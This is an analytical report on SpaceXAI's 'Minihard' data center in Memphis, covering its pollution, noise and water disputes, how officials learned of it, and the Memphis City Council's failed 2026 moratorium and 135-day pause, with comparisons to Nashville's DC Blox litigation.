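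According to the state's list of turbines, only 14 of the 69 had catalytic controls in July, and they supplied about 11% of the expected output. The other 55 used demineralized water, a simpler method that reduces nitrogen oxides by cooling the flame. The company must remove the 14 cleaner turbines by the end of 2026, while 42 of the others can stay into 2027. Unless the company adds controls to those 42, the temporary turbines still running in 2027 will pollute more per unit of power than the 14 it removed.

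The air-quality claim is harder to check. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant, put up three monitors, and a preliminary analysis of four months of readings found fine particles above the EPA's daily health standard about a third of the time. Scientific American, which reported the results, notes that the monitors could not show how much of the pollution came from the plant. Similarly, clean air at the company's monitors would not prove that the turbines emit little. The American Lung Association has given both Shelby County and DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, an F for ozone, but Shelby's grades cover 2022 to 2024, before the first turbines arrived in Southaven.

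On June 8, 2026, Logsdon and two other residents filed a proposed class action against xAI, SpaceX and MZX Tech over noise, alleging lost sleep and falling property values. An acoustics firm reported in March that low-frequency noise from the plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. The company has built a $7 million sound wall and promises silencers and quieter permanent turbines.

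### Cooling and water

Cooling is probably the system Minihard shares least with its neighbors. Macrohard and Macroharder each have arrays of dry coolers, large banks of fans that release heat into the air without evaporating water. Epoch AI expects SpaceXAI to add three more similar arrays. The existing arrays stand beside the buildings they serve, so at least one of the new ones is probably for Minihard.

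If so, the building should need little water. In May 2025, MLGW said that the Tulane Road site drew on a main four to six inches wide, compared with 20 inches at Colossus 1, and that the company had not asked for more. Dry cooling would explain why the site could manage with so little, though the company's plans may have changed since then.

The larger water dispute concerns a recycling plant near Colossus 1. In 2024, the company committed to building the $80 million plant, which would clean treated wastewater for industrial use. It would supply 13 million gallons a day to the data center, a TVA power plant, the Nucor steel mill and others, so that they would take less from the Memphis aquifer, the underground source of the city's drinking water. Local officials never secured a binding agreement.

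The company paused construction in April 2026, with the plant partly built. Musk wrote on X that the company needed to finish Colossus 2 first and would then build the recycling plant. McGowen later told the city council that MLGW had learned of the pause "at the same time as everyone else". Sarah Houston, who runs the advocacy group Protect Our Aquifer, said finishing the plant would cost another $100 million. That is more than the plant's entire original budget, so either the cost has risen a great deal or the two figures cover different work.

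The restart date has also moved. In early June, company representatives told Pallone's staff that the pause would last four months, which would have meant a restart in August. On June 23, after meeting with SpaceXAI's president, Michael Nicolls, Mayor Young said that work might not resume until March 2027. The company must begin shutting down the 42 remaining temporary turbines that same month.

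## How the project became public and what officials knew

The planning agency for Memphis and Shelby County had a permit application for Minihard by early March 2026, almost five months before Musk named the building. Local reporters covered the application right away but did not know what the building was for. In August, council member JB Smiley Jr. said that neither the council nor residents had known about the project.

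### The March permit application

The Memphis Business Journal reported the story first, and the Daily Memphian's *XAI files $659 million building permit* (2026) followed on the afternoon of March 3. That week's coverage gave the building's address, height, floor area and cost, but not its function. Teslarati, Larkin and Data Center Map all note that the company had not disclosed or confirmed the use. They probably count as one source, since the first two cite Data Center Dynamics and Data Center Map's entry closely matches their wording.

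Some trade writers assumed it was a data center anyway. On March 4, the directory Baxtel published an article by Oladimeji (2026), *Elon Musk’s xAI to Spend $659M on New Memphis Data Center Facility*, which linked the building to the company's goal of one million GPUs. Data Center Map also listed it as a data center. Neither offered evidence beyond the permit and the location, but the guess was reasonable because the site was next to Macrohard and an office block or ordinary warehouse would not normally cost about $2,100 per square foot.

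Planning staff may have known more than the reporters did. To approve a building by right, they have to check that the zoning code allows its proposed use, so the application should have described that use at least in general terms. The description could still have been vague. Strebig reported that when SpaceXAI sought approval for its next building in Southaven, officials there voted on a "data storage warehouse". Only the Memphis file would show what the company wrote about Minihard.

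The press coverage doesn't include the date the agency approved the permit. Half the roof was in place by mid-June, so staff presumably approved at least the early construction work in the spring. No report suggests that the company built without permission.

### From the permit to Musk's post

Company executives spoke that spring about building more data centers, but did not say where. At a White House event, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, promised 1.2 GW of power for the supercomputer on the state line. "That will be for every additional data center as well," she added, according to Teslarati.

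The passage in SpaceX's prospectus about a "next phase of expansion" probably gave no notice of a fourth data center either, because it most likely describes Macroharder. SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a supplementary document for investors, dates the second amendment to the registration statement to June 3.

Epoch AI's satellite images showed the half-finished roof by mid-June. SemiAnalysis told its paying clients about the building on June 23, five weeks before Musk's post.

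Musk made the building's name, purpose and computing equipment public on July 29, without a formal announcement, when he replied to an X user's drone footage of the campus. His reply began "To the right is Minihard" and gave the number and type of chips.

The next day, Hardiman reported in the Daily Memphian that Musk "appeared to acknowledge" a new data center. Other outlets used stronger words. Wittenberg wrote that Musk had "announced" the facility, and Cleanroom Technology's *Musk confirms fourth SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis* said he had confirmed plans for one. "Acknowledge" is the most accurate word, because the building was already under construction and someone else had just filmed it.

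SpaceXAI runs a web page for statements about its Memphis-area facilities. The statement it posted there on July 30, the same day as the Daily Memphian's story, covered the Southaven turbines, the permanent power plant and noise, but not Minihard. In late November the page still didn't mention the building.

The company included Minihard in a presentation. Sawyer Merritt, an X user, shared a clip of it on the evening of August 11, Memphis time, according to the timestamp Basenor gives. By a week before the council met, the company had confirmed the building twice, and both times the news had spread through X.

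### What Smiley and Pearson said

At the council meeting on August 18, Smiley said the council had not known about the building and that the "community and residents did not know" either. Wittenberg, who quoted the remark, reported that Smiley had learned of the project through social media. Smiley also said the council deserved respect from the people behind the data centers.

Other outlets reported his position slightly differently. According to the Memphis Flyer, he said that earlier conversations about data center expansion had left out both the council and residents. Word In Black reported that he accused Musk and SpaceXAI of keeping elected officials uninformed. These complaints about what the company told people are easier to defend than the claim that nobody knew, because someone could read about a permit in the news without hearing from the company.

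Smiley had not always sided with the company's harshest critics. The Memphis Flyer reported that at a 2025 committee meeting, he cut off fellow council member Yolanda Cooper-Sutton's microphone because she was getting personal, after she told a company representative that Musk "does not do good business". This makes it harder to dismiss his complaint as long-standing hostility to the company, though it doesn't verify his account of Minihard.

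State Representative Justin Pearson made a similar complaint the day before the August meeting. He said that SpaceXAI had put up the building "right under our noses", and that the people who would live with the consequences had neither known about it nor had a say. There is no record of a public hearing on Minihard, which supports his claim that they had no say. His claim that they did not know is weaker, because the building's permit had been in the news.

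Musk's post went up on July 29, 20 days before the meeting. Larkin links to the post and gives that date, and the Daily Memphian's July 30 story rules out a date in August. Wittenberg, writing for E&E News, dated the post to "two weeks ago", which is probably a loose estimate. That makes the response look a little faster than it was, but the sponsors still moved quickly, since the moratorium appeared on the council's agenda late in the week before the meeting, about two weeks after the post. The reports don't give the day Smiley first saw the news.

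### How much of the project was a surprise

Word In Black wrote that SpaceXAI had announced "surprise plans" for a fourth data center. Whether "surprise" is fair depends on which facts about the project the word refers to.

| Information | When it became public | How |
|---|---|---|
| The company's purchase of land in the 5400 block of Tulane Road | March 7, 2025 | Property records and a Greater Memphis Chamber announcement |
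| The new building's address, size, height and cost | By March 3–4, 2026 | Press reports on the permit application |
| Its use as a data center | July 29, 2026, though trade sites had assumed it in March | Musk's reply on X |
| The number and type of chips | July 29, 2026 | Musk's reply on X |
| Its power demand | The company has not published it | Outside estimates only |

Smiley's claim that residents did not know is too broad when applied to the first two rows of the table. Anyone who followed local business news could have known in March that Musk's company wanted to put up a $659 million building beside its existing data center. The reports don't show any council member asking about it between then and July.

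However, a news story is a poor substitute for official notice, because it reaches only the people who happen to read it and gives neighbors no chance to object. Even someone who read all the March coverage could not have known that the building would hold 220,000 chips or need an estimated 500 MW for its computing equipment, about as much as both clusters at Macrohard. A floor area of 312,000 square feet would not have suggested a load that large. "Surprise" therefore fairly describes the data center's scale, but not the existence of a building project.

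Some confusion remained after Musk's post. Smiley said in August that the company was already building the data center. But Word In Black reported that council chair Jana Swearengen-Washington said a pause would let the city analyze the environmental impact of the "proposed" fourth data center. If that paraphrase is accurate, the chair may not have known how far construction had come. The word "proposed" may be the outlet's own, though, since its article described the building as a plan throughout.

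### Why there was no council vote

"The only thing that we can do is land use," council member Rhonda Logan said in October, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*. She said Musk had been able to buy land in Memphis and build and open his facility there because the land "was zoned industrial".

Logan was talking about how Musk came to Memphis, so she probably meant Colossus 1. Her reasoning applies to Minihard if its parcel is also zoned industrial, as Hardiman's reporting suggests. In that case, the company could build by right, with permits from planning staff and no council vote.

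Smiley told the council that the city did not regulate how close data centers could be to schools and neighborhoods, how much noise they could make or what they should invest in the community. *City Council talks data center pause and votes on new MATA board* (Dries, 2026) reported that the sponsors of the moratorium wanted time to add such rules to the Unified Development Code, the local zoning code. Without them, staff had no data center standards to apply to Minihard, regardless of how much power it would use.

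Two other features of the project kept it off public agendas. SpaceXAI had to go before the council for the wastewater plant's site, but it already owned the land for this project and did not have to do so. It also planned to use electricity from its own plant in Mississippi, so it could start building without asking MLGW and TVA for a large amount of grid power.

On August 18, the day it first voted on the moratorium, the council was also due to decide how to spend nearly $3.3 million generated by SpaceXAI's Paul R. Lowry Road property. According to the Memphis Flyer, the money was for projects within five miles of that site, including $1.4 million for home repairs and $100,000 for environmental monitoring. That decision did not require SpaceXAI to tell the council what it was building on Tulane Road.

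In Southaven, by contrast, residents could learn the location, size and general purpose of the company's next data center before construction of the data hall began. The planning commission unanimously approved the site plans for the building, at 8425 Tulane Road, and on September 1 the mayor and Board of Aldermen approved its design. The city's planning director publicly described it as a data storage facility of roughly 660,000 square feet.

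Even so, the vote gave officials limited power. Alderman Charlie Hoots, who cast the only vote against the design, told Strebig that he wished the city had "an ordinance on data centers". Southaven had already agreed to trade the company the land for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new city facilities. With a similar vote in Memphis, the council would have learned about Minihard earlier, but members would not necessarily have had grounds to reject it.

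### Who in government knew

The Division of Planning and Development held the permit file by March, so part of local government had some notice of the project. Smiley's claim that there was no notice covered only the council and residents. Planning staff have not said publicly whether they knew the building was a data center, or whether they told the mayor or any council member.

Mayor Paul Young had met with SpaceXAI's president, Michael Nicolls, by June 23, when construction of Minihard was well under way, but there is no record of whether they discussed it. Cardozo (2026) reported in *Paul Young defiende pausa de 135 días para nuevas solicitudes* that in October Young publicly defended the council's pause on new data center applications. There is no record of him saying when he learned about Minihard.

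MLGW has not publicly said when it learned of the building either. Its earlier statements show how little a utility might hear about a customer that makes its own power. MLGW (2025) said in July that it was supplying about 0.5 MW to 5420 Tulane Road, the Macrohard address, under a general services agreement. It said it had no new contracts there and was not powering Colossus 2. It referred questions about the data center's power to the company.

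MLGW knew that the company had large ambitions for Tulane Road. *XAI's second data center could use enough electricity* (Hardiman, 2025) reports that the 1.1 GW they had discussed by May 2025 would be enough for about 40% of Memphis. But MLGW would not have learned from a discussion about power that the company planned a second building on the Memphis side.

### The Chamber and the company

The Greater Memphis Chamber had introduced the company's first two Memphis sites. The Chamber's president presented Colossus 1 in June 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that Musk had chosen the city. In March 2025, the Chamber announced the Tulane Road purchase the same day property records showed the transfer, according to the TV station WREG. The Star's *Elon Musk's xAI buys new property in Memphis amid supercomputer expansion* (2025) reported the purchase on March 8. The Chamber described a property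 of one million square feet, the size of the existing warehouse, and there is no sign that it mentioned plans for a second building.

| Data center | When the project became public | How |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | June 2024 | The Chamber presented it |
| Macrohard | March 7, 2025 | The Chamber announced the purchase |
| Macroharder | December 30, 2025 | Musk posted on X, and Mississippi's governor announced it formally on January 8 |
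| Minihard | July 29, 2026 | Musk replied to drone footage on X |
| 8425 Tulane Road, Southaven | By September 1, 2026 | City officials voted on the design |

The company had started work before telling the public on earlier projects too. Epoch AI dates the start of construction at Colossus 1 to April 2024, more than a month before the Chamber's presentation, and the Memphis Flyer wrote that the news took the city "largely by surprise". According to the Daily Memphian's *Colossus*, contractors were cutting down pines at Macrohard in late February 2025, before the public knew what the warehouse would become. The Chamber's announcement came days later.

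Minihard stands out because no public official or business group introduced it. The Office of Governor Tate Reeves published a statement on Macroharder in which Musk thanked the governor for his support. There is no record of a comparable announcement for Minihard from the city, the Chamber or SpaceXAI.

The Chamber urged the council to vote no on the moratorium and said it was committed to making sure that any additional data centers invested sustainably in the community. In its statement, as the Memphis Flyer reported it, the Chamber did not say whether it had known about Minihard or whether the council should have been told.

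SpaceXAI does not appear to have publicly answered Smiley's complaint. When the company bought the Tulane Road land in 2025, its representative Brent Mayo promised to keep "expanding alongside this community", but there is no record that he or anyone else at the company briefed the council on the new building. In November, Musk was again the one who confirmed the next two Colossus 2 sites, the Daily Memphian reported, while the company and its subsidiaries continued to buy land in Southaven.

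## The August ordinance for a one-year pause

Planning staff could approve a data center on industrial land without asking the council, so the sponsors of the August ordinance aimed it at the staff's permits. The ordinance would stop the "acceptance, processing, approval, and issuance" of permits for zoning, land use, construction and related infrastructure, according to the start of its title, which is reproduced in the 512 Pixels blog post *Memphis Moves Forward on Proposed 12-Month Data Center Moratorium*. Hardiman, in *Council committee passes data center pause*, summarized a copy of the ordinance more narrowly, as a block on building permits and site plans for new data centers.

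Pausing the "acceptance" of applications, not just their approval, would prevent developers from getting a filing date during the pause. They could otherwise use that date to argue later that staff had to judge their applications by the rules in force when they filed.

### What the ordinance covered

According to the text printed in the Memphis Flyer, the ordinance defines a data center as any site, from a single building to a campus, whose main purpose is to hold or run computer servers or other equipment that processes, transmits or stores digital information. The definition also includes the cooling systems, backup generators, substations and batteries that support the site.

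The definition sets no minimum size, whereas the one-year moratorium in City of Knoxville's *City Council Approves North Waterfront Plan, Data Center Moratorium* (2026) applies to large data centers. The Memphis wording would also have covered a small server building and, because it lists telecommunications infrastructure, perhaps a phone company's equipment hub. It probably would not have covered an office block with a server room in the basement, since such a building isn't designed mainly for servers.

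The pause would have lasted one year and allowed data centers that were already running, including Colossus 1 and Macrohard, to continue operating. Hardiman noted that Musk's existing sites are all in industrial districts, but the published wording does not mention districts, so the city could not have issued the building permit a new data center would need, even on industrial land.

The council would have used the year to write data center rules into the Unified Development Code. Word In Black lists pollution, noise and buffer zones between data centers and homes among the subjects. Council chair Jana Swearengen-Washington also called for community benefit arrangements, training pipelines and hiring commitments. Those would be harder to put into a zoning code than distances and noise limits, so the city might have had to negotiate them with each developer.

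### The sponsors and the first vote

Reports agree on two of the three sponsors, Smiley and Swearengen-Washington, but differ on the third. On August 17, the day before the meeting, the Memphis Flyer named Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, a longtime opponent of the company. The next day it named Jerri Green. Word In Black later named Green too and reported that Green was also the Democratic candidate for governor.

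Green is more likely to have been a sponsor, because the Flyer's second article quotes the ordinance, while the paper wrote its first before it had details on the moratorium's length or the definition of a data center. The first list may have been a mistake, or the sponsors may have changed before the meeting. Cooper-Sutton later worked on a separate proposal. According to the Memphis Flyer, she said in September that she and Shelby County Commissioner Erika Sugarmon had been preparing a framework for data centers, but that the council had told her she could not move forward with it.

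A council committee approved the ordinance on August 18, and all 13 members of the full council voted for it on first reading that afternoon. The same day's agenda included nearly $3.3 million in tax revenue from Colossus 1 for nine nearby projects, because the city has agreed to invest 25% of the site's tax revenue within five miles of it, according to West Kentucky Star.

Support for the ordinance was weaker than the unanimous vote suggested. A yes on first reading advanced the ordinance without making it law, so members could vote for it while they still had doubts. Councilwoman Janika White had asked in committee whether it could expose the city to lawsuits. The Daily Memphian reported that by September 1, when the second reading was on the agenda, two members had proposed regulatory frameworks as a middle ground and others were using procedural moves to delay those proposals. In October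 the moratorium failed, and the council passed a 135-day pause instead.

### Whether it could have stopped Minihard

The ordinance almost certainly could not have stopped Minihard. The company had applied for its building permit in March, and staff had presumably approved at least the early work before half the roof went on in June. All four steps in the ordinance's title concern permits that the city has not yet issued, and none involves revoking a permit or ordering a builder to stop.

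| Date in 2026 | Minihard | The ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Permit application on file | Not yet proposed |
| Mid-June | Half the roof in place | Not yet proposed |
| August 18 | Under construction | First reading, 13–0 |
| September 1 | Under construction | Second reading on the agenda |
| October | Nearing completion | Voted down |
| Early November | Finished or nearly finished | No longer pending |

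The ordinance would have come late even if it had passed quickly. The second reading was set for two weeks after the first, and at that pace the third vote could have come in mid-September, about seven weeks after SemiAnalysis described Minihard as finishing construction.

The ordinance might still have delayed parts of the project. A building this large usually needs several permits, and public reports on Minihard do not show which ones the city had issued by September. If the company still needed approval for cooling equipment or a substation, the pause could have delayed that approval, because the definition includes both.

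That would have depended on whether Minihard counted as a new data center. It was not yet running, which suggests it did. But under the definition, a "campus" can be a data center, and SpaceX treats Colossus 2 as a single training cluster. The company could have argued that Minihard was one more building at an existing data center. The sponsors would probably have disagreed, since the Flyer reported that council members presented the ordinance as a way to regulate expansions.

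Swearengen-Washington's remark about analyzing the fourth data center's environmental impact, as paraphrased by Word In Black, is compatible with this reading. The city could study Minihard's noise or its demand for power and water even if it could not stop the project, and could use the results to write rules for later buildings. In the outlet's direct quotation, she promised "a full review of noise, environmental impact, and infrastructure strain" without naming Minihard. The city did not need a moratorium to do such a study, but a moratorium would have put other projects on hold while the study went on.

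### The case for a pause

The sponsors based their case on the zoning code's lack of data center standards. A building that staff approve under the existing code may stand for decades. Without a pause, developers who expected stricter rules would have had a reason to file applications quickly. Swearengen-Washington said the moratorium would give the council "time and a voice" and was not a ban.

Protect Our Aquifer, a local water advocacy group, accepted that the ordinance would not "close or reverse" any existing data center. It wanted the city to spend the 12 months writing "the rules that should have existed for over two years". The group asked for minimum standards on water sources, air pollution, public notice and community benefits. It also wanted voting seats for residents directly affected by data centers, alongside experts from different industries, and a detailed schedule for the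 unfinished water recycling plant.

Of these requests, public notice most closely matches Smiley's complaint about Minihard. Neighbors and council members could have learned about the building in March if the code had required the city to notify them of data center applications. The council could have passed such a requirement without a moratorium, but any project filed in the meantime might have been exempt.

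State Representative Justin Pearson, who was running for Congress, lives three miles from Colossus 1. "People should never be sacrificed to serve technology," he said in a statement that the Flyer published the day before the vote. In his op-ed, he counted two gigawatts for the company's four data centers and compared that to the power needs of a million homes.

Pearson's figures support stricter rules better than they support this ordinance. All of the two gigawatts came from buildings that were running or well under construction, and the ordinance would not have affected the running ones. It would have helped by keeping the total from growing while the city wrote rules.

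Elsewhere in Tennessee, Warren, Knox and Coffee counties and Nashville had all paused data center permits by mid-August, according to the Flyer. Word In Black counted at least 15 states that had considered statewide pauses or similar restrictions. On the day of the Memphis vote, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, called for an 18-month moratorium in Tennessee and four other southeastern states. If all five had adopted one, developers would have had less reason to leave Memphis for a neighboring state, though Mississippi was not among them.

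### The case against it

The Greater Memphis Chamber asked the council to vote no. It argued that other communities oppose data centers because "they lack the power, infrastructure, water capacity, or logistical ..." to support them. The Chamber believed that Memphis had these things and that a moratorium would make the city lose its advantage in attracting data centers when it was greatest.

SpaceXAI's own experience makes the claim about power hard to accept. The company built a gas plant in Mississippi because the grid could not supply Colossus 2 on its schedule, and in August it was still asking TVA for more power. The claim about water is also weak because the plant that was supposed to reduce industrial demand on the aquifer was unfinished. Memphis did not have enough capacity ready for its largest data center customer, though it may well have more than rival cities.

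The Chamber's point about competition is stronger because Memphis borders Mississippi. Macroharder is just over half a mile from Minihard, and a Memphis ordinance could not have stopped SpaceXAI from building more on the Mississippi side. If it had done so, Memphis would have lost the tax revenue and any say over the design, while its residents would still have lived near the new buildings. The company was already planning its next building in Southaven, even without a moratorium in Memphis.

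Kelly Lomax, chief financial officer of the Memphis company Dunavant Enterprises and president of its logistics business, made a different objection in a guest column, *We can have data centers while also protecting Memphis and Memphians* (2026). Lomax wrote that "a blanket moratorium fixes none of the problems" and that it would stop new construction jobs and growth in the tax base while leaving the existing plants where they were. Lomax also acknowledged that some neighbors felt unheard and called that a gap "we have to close".

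Lomax was right that the ordinance would have done nothing about the turbines, noise or water use that had caused most of the complaints. Protect Our Aquifer answered that the pause was meant for the next data center. Both positions leave room for new rules, but they differ on whether construction should continue while the city writes them.

If the $3.3 million for neighborhoods near Colossus 1 is the 25% share, the site produced about $13 million in tax revenue in fiscal year 2026. Delaying a similar project by a year would postpone roughly that much, and if the developer built in Southaven instead, Memphis would lose that revenue permanently.

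Some council members, including Philip Spinosa, tried to respond to both sides by introducing frameworks to regulate data centers without first stopping them. Community organizer Amber Sherman told the council that residents had asked for "a very clear data center moratorium", not a framework, and accused the council of trying to appease businesses and donors. Nashville's experience suggests a city may not need a full year to write rules. WPLN, a Nashville public radio station, reported that officials there proposed and passed both a moratorium and data center regulations in less than two months.

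### The legal doubts

White asked in committee whether the ordinance could lead to lawsuits and other "potential collateral consequences". Two weeks later, the council's longtime attorney openly questioned whether the moratorium was legal, the Daily Memphian reported. Court cases elsewhere suggest some grounds on which a developer might have challenged it.

One argument against a moratorium is that the local government lacks the power to impose it. In Texas, a developer with contracts to buy more than 800 acres sued Hill County on May 27, arguing that its moratorium "exceeded its lawful powers". The county rescinded the moratorium by June 5, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The case shows how quickly a lawsuit can make a local government back down, but it is a poor guide to the law in Memphis. Texas counties generally cannot block development, whereas Memphis already controls land use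 through its zoning code.

Another ground for challenging a moratorium is that a long enough freeze takes property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids. On August 14, four days before the first reading in Memphis, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee revived a lawsuit by a Nashville developer that had waited four years for a permit decision. Pacific Legal Foundation (2026), which called the ruling a victory for the developer, says the city had put an indefinite hold on the application. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the developer was owed anything. A fixed one-year pause is much easier to defend, though repeated extensions would make it look more like the Nashville hold.

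The state legislature could also have overridden a Memphis moratorium, even one the courts upheld, by restricting local regulation of data centers. State Senator Heidi Campbell, a Nashville Democrat, said in August that she would introduce a bill to guarantee local governments the authority to approve or reject data centers. According to the Flyer, she acted amid concern that the General Assembly might restrict local regulation instead.

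### DC Blox's challenge in Nashville

The closest test of such a pause in Tennessee is a federal lawsuit that DC Blox, an Atlanta data center developer, filed on August 11, a week before the Memphis vote. The company had planned to build beside the Nashville Zoo. On July 21, the Metro Council, which governs Nashville and Davidson County, unanimously paused all data center permits until December 1 and passed permanent regulations at the same meeting, Nashville Scene reported.

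DC Blox called the moratorium a "targeted attack". Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the company argued the city had acted hastily after news of the project came out and had violated the company's right to equal protection. According to Nashville Banner's *DC Blox sues Metro over new regulations delaying data center*, the company also said it had secured the necessary permits before the rules changed.

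SpaceXAI could have made a similar equal protection argument in Memphis, because Smiley had said publicly that Minihard prompted the proposal. But the Memphis ordinance would have been harder to portray as an attack on one company, because it exempted SpaceXAI's running data centers and would have blocked every other developer's new ones.

In early October a federal judge dismissed the DC Blox suit without ruling on whether moratoriums are legal. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* says the judge found the company inconsistent about which kind of property interest it was claiming. The dismissal was without prejudice, so DC Blox could file again.

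Accounts differ on how much of the case survived. Akers, in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*, describes the suit as "largely dismissed". Byrom's (2026) short item on a radio station's website, *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*, first says that the judge dismissed the lawsuit and then that the judge dismissed three of nine claims. Byrom adds that the company had 21 days to file a clearer version and that the judge refused to block the city's rules in the meantime. The count of three fits poorly with the other reports and may be a misreading of the order.

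The dispute then turned to vested rights, which let a developer finish a project under the rules that applied before a change. Tennessee's Vested Property Rights Act of 2014 governs these rights, but judges have disagreed about how it works. In Judge Usman's opinion in *Steven Snyder, et al. v. Second Avenue Nashville Property, LLC, et al*, the state appeals court found that a trial court had misapplied the act by holding that two zoning ordinances gave developers vested rights.

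Nashville's zoning administrator, Joel Hargis, sided with DC Blox on which rules applied. In a November 10 letter quoted in the Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026), he argued that state law required the city to apply the rules in effect when the company filed. He had first classified the project as an office, after conceptual discussions in March. On July 17, after receiving floor plans, he reclassified it as a warehouse, reasoning that most of the building would store computers. The existing zoning allowed both uses.

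That classification shows how a data center can get approval under a code that has no data center category. Memphis planners may have classified Minihard the same way, just as Southaven officials described SpaceXAI's next building as a warehouse.

The zoo and council member Courtney Johnston appealed Hargis's decision to Nashville's Board of Zoning Appeals. At the hearing on December 3, DC Blox's attorney, Doug Sloan, said a developer's rights vest "at the time of the application". The zoo's attorney, Bill Herbert, replied that they vest when the city issues a building permit. The board ruled unanimously that DC Blox had not established vested rights, according to The Nashville Focal's *Metro Zoning Board Rejects DC BLOX Data Center Near Nashville Zoo* (2026). Montesinos (2026) confirms in *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center* that the company cannot proceed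 under the old rules.

The new regulations, which prohibit large data centers within half a mile of places such as zoos, therefore block the project. DC Blox said it was considering its next steps. A federal judge was also due to hear the company on December 1. The Focal called this hearing an appeal of the dismissal, but it more likely concerned a renewed version of the suit, since a panel of judges normally hears appeals. The Focal's December 4 report on the zoning ruling does not mention the hearing's outcome.

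Nashville's moratorium had expired two days before the zoning board ruled. The permanent regulations that the city had passed alongside it stopped DC Blox. Memphis was proposing to pause first and write its rules later, so its ordinance would have given lasting protection only if the council had finished those rules within the year.

A zoning board's decision in Nashville does not bind Memphis, and a court may disagree with it. But the difference between the two attorneys' theories matters little for Minihard. Under Sloan's, the building would be protected because the company applied about five months before the Memphis ordinance appeared. Under Herbert's, it would be protected once the city issued the permit, which had probably happened by June. A developer whose Memphis application was still pending when a moratorium took effect would have been in a much weaker position, similar to DC Blox's.

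## The October votes and the 135-day pause

On October 20, 2026, the Memphis City Council split 6–6 on the moratorium that all 13 members had supported at its first reading in August. The ordinance failed for lack of a majority. The council then voted 7–5 to halt data center approvals for 135 days. By then, Minihard was close to completion, and SpaceXAI was planning its next buildings in Mississippi, outside the city's control.

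### The alternatives in September

Resistance to the moratorium became public on September 1, when the ordinance was due for its second reading. The Daily Memphian reported that two council members offered regulatory frameworks as a compromise and that other members tried to delay those items with procedural moves. Philip Spinosa proposed one of the frameworks. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton probably proposed the other, since she said that month that the council had told her she could not move forward with the one she was preparing.

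The members who tried to delay the frameworks probably supported the moratorium, since a framework on the same agenda gave colleagues with doubts about the moratorium something else to vote for.

The ordinance evidently passed its second reading, because it was up for a final vote on October 6. That was five weeks after September 1, although the council had scheduled the first two readings only two weeks apart.

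### The October 6 meeting

On October 6, the council postponed the final vote for another two weeks, and the crowd erupted. TMZ's *Elon Musk Data Center Fight Sparks Chaos at Memphis City Council Meeting* (2026), which includes the council's own video, says more than 100 people packed the meeting. Daily Memphian's *City Council business paused after data center discord* puts the crowd at City Hall in the hundreds. Both can be right if many people were outside the council chamber.

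Protesters chanted "this is our city", and two women fought in the lobby. Police moved in, and the council ended the meeting early. The Daily Memphian's headline called council business "paused", but TMZ wrote the next morning that the rest of the meeting had been shut down.

In a later CNN story, *After a city council meeting on data centers devolved into chaos*, Gainor (2026) recalled protests, calls to police and a fist fight. By TMZ's account, the postponement set off the disorder, so the disorder cannot explain the delay. The council's reason for waiting is unclear.

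Cooper-Sutton and Smiley had both criticized SpaceXAI, but they ended up on opposite sides that night. Cooper-Sutton, who had voted in 2025 against selling the company land, argued with the protesters and accused Smiley of repeatedly confusing people. Smiley said the council should have listened to the residents who came. TMZ reported both exchanges secondhand. If they are accurate, members who criticized the company did not necessarily agree about the moratorium.

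### The two votes on October 20

A large crowd returned two weeks later to support the moratorium. Johnathan Isom, cofounder of the community service group Young Minds United, told the council that residents needed it "not to stop progress, but to give our city time to study the risks", according to a report by the news service The Center Square, carried in West Kentucky Star.

| Measure | Yes | No | Result |
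|---|---|---|---|
| Longer moratorium | 6 | 6 | Failed |
| 135-day halt on approvals | 7 | 5 | Passed |

Johnson (2026) reports the same 6–6 result in the Memphis Flyer article *Community Members React to Failed Data Center Moratorium Vote*. Only 12 of the 13 members voted on each measure. DemCast USA, Canter and Carter (2026) say in *Data Centers Are on Your Ballot. Memphis Lost by One Vote* that one member was absent. They campaign on the issue in their newsletter, but the vote totals fit that explanation. They also correctly note that one more yes would have passed the moratorium.

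The totals do not identify who was on each side, but they do limit the possibilities. If the same 12 members voted both times, at least one supporter of the longer moratorium also voted for the short pause, and so did at least one opponent. Beyond that, two very different splits would produce the same numbers:

- All six supporters of the longer moratorium accepted the short pause as a fallback, and one opponent joined them. In that case, five members opposed any pause.
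- All six opponents voted for the short pause as a substitute, and one supporter joined them. In that case, five members rejected it because they wanted something longer.

A mixture of the two is also possible. The split affects the chances of extending the pause when it ends. Under the first split, an extension would have six likely votes and need one more. Under the second, most of the members who passed the pause had just voted against a longer one.

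### Whether the failed measure was for one year or 18 months

News outlets gave three lengths for the failed moratorium. CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium*, published that night, reported one year, as did BDCnetwork's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026), a construction trade article from November 2. CNN's *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development* (Gainor and Reiss, 2026) and West Kentucky Star both reported 18 months. Daily Memphian's *City Council votes down data center pause* called the moratorium "indefinite".

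The proposal began as a one-year pause. That was the length in the August text, and Dries gave the same length on August 31, as did TMZ on October 7. On the morning of the vote, Gainor wrote that the council would consider a pause of "up to a year".

That evening, the same reporter co-wrote the CNN story that gave the figure as 18 months. She would have had little reason to change it unless she had learned something new that day. The West Kentucky Star article supports the change. Its reporter had evidently followed the debate, since the article quotes a resident's testimony and a council member's remarks. The DemCast newsletter also gives 18 months, but it links to CNN and adds no separate evidence.

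The council most likely voted on an 18-month moratorium, after someone lengthened the original one-year proposal at or shortly before the meeting. CBS News and BDCnetwork could have taken "one year" from the agenda or earlier coverage, but CNN and The Center Square are less likely to have reported "18 months" if nobody had proposed it.

The Daily Memphian called the moratorium "indefinite," which also suggests that the final version was no longer a simple one-year pause. The amended text may have kept the moratorium in place until new rules were adopted, for up to 18 months. That would reconcile the two descriptions, but confirming it requires the text the council voted on.

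### What changed after the 13–0 vote

All 13 members voted yes in August, so the six who voted no in October had all switched their votes, though some may never have intended to pass the ordinance.

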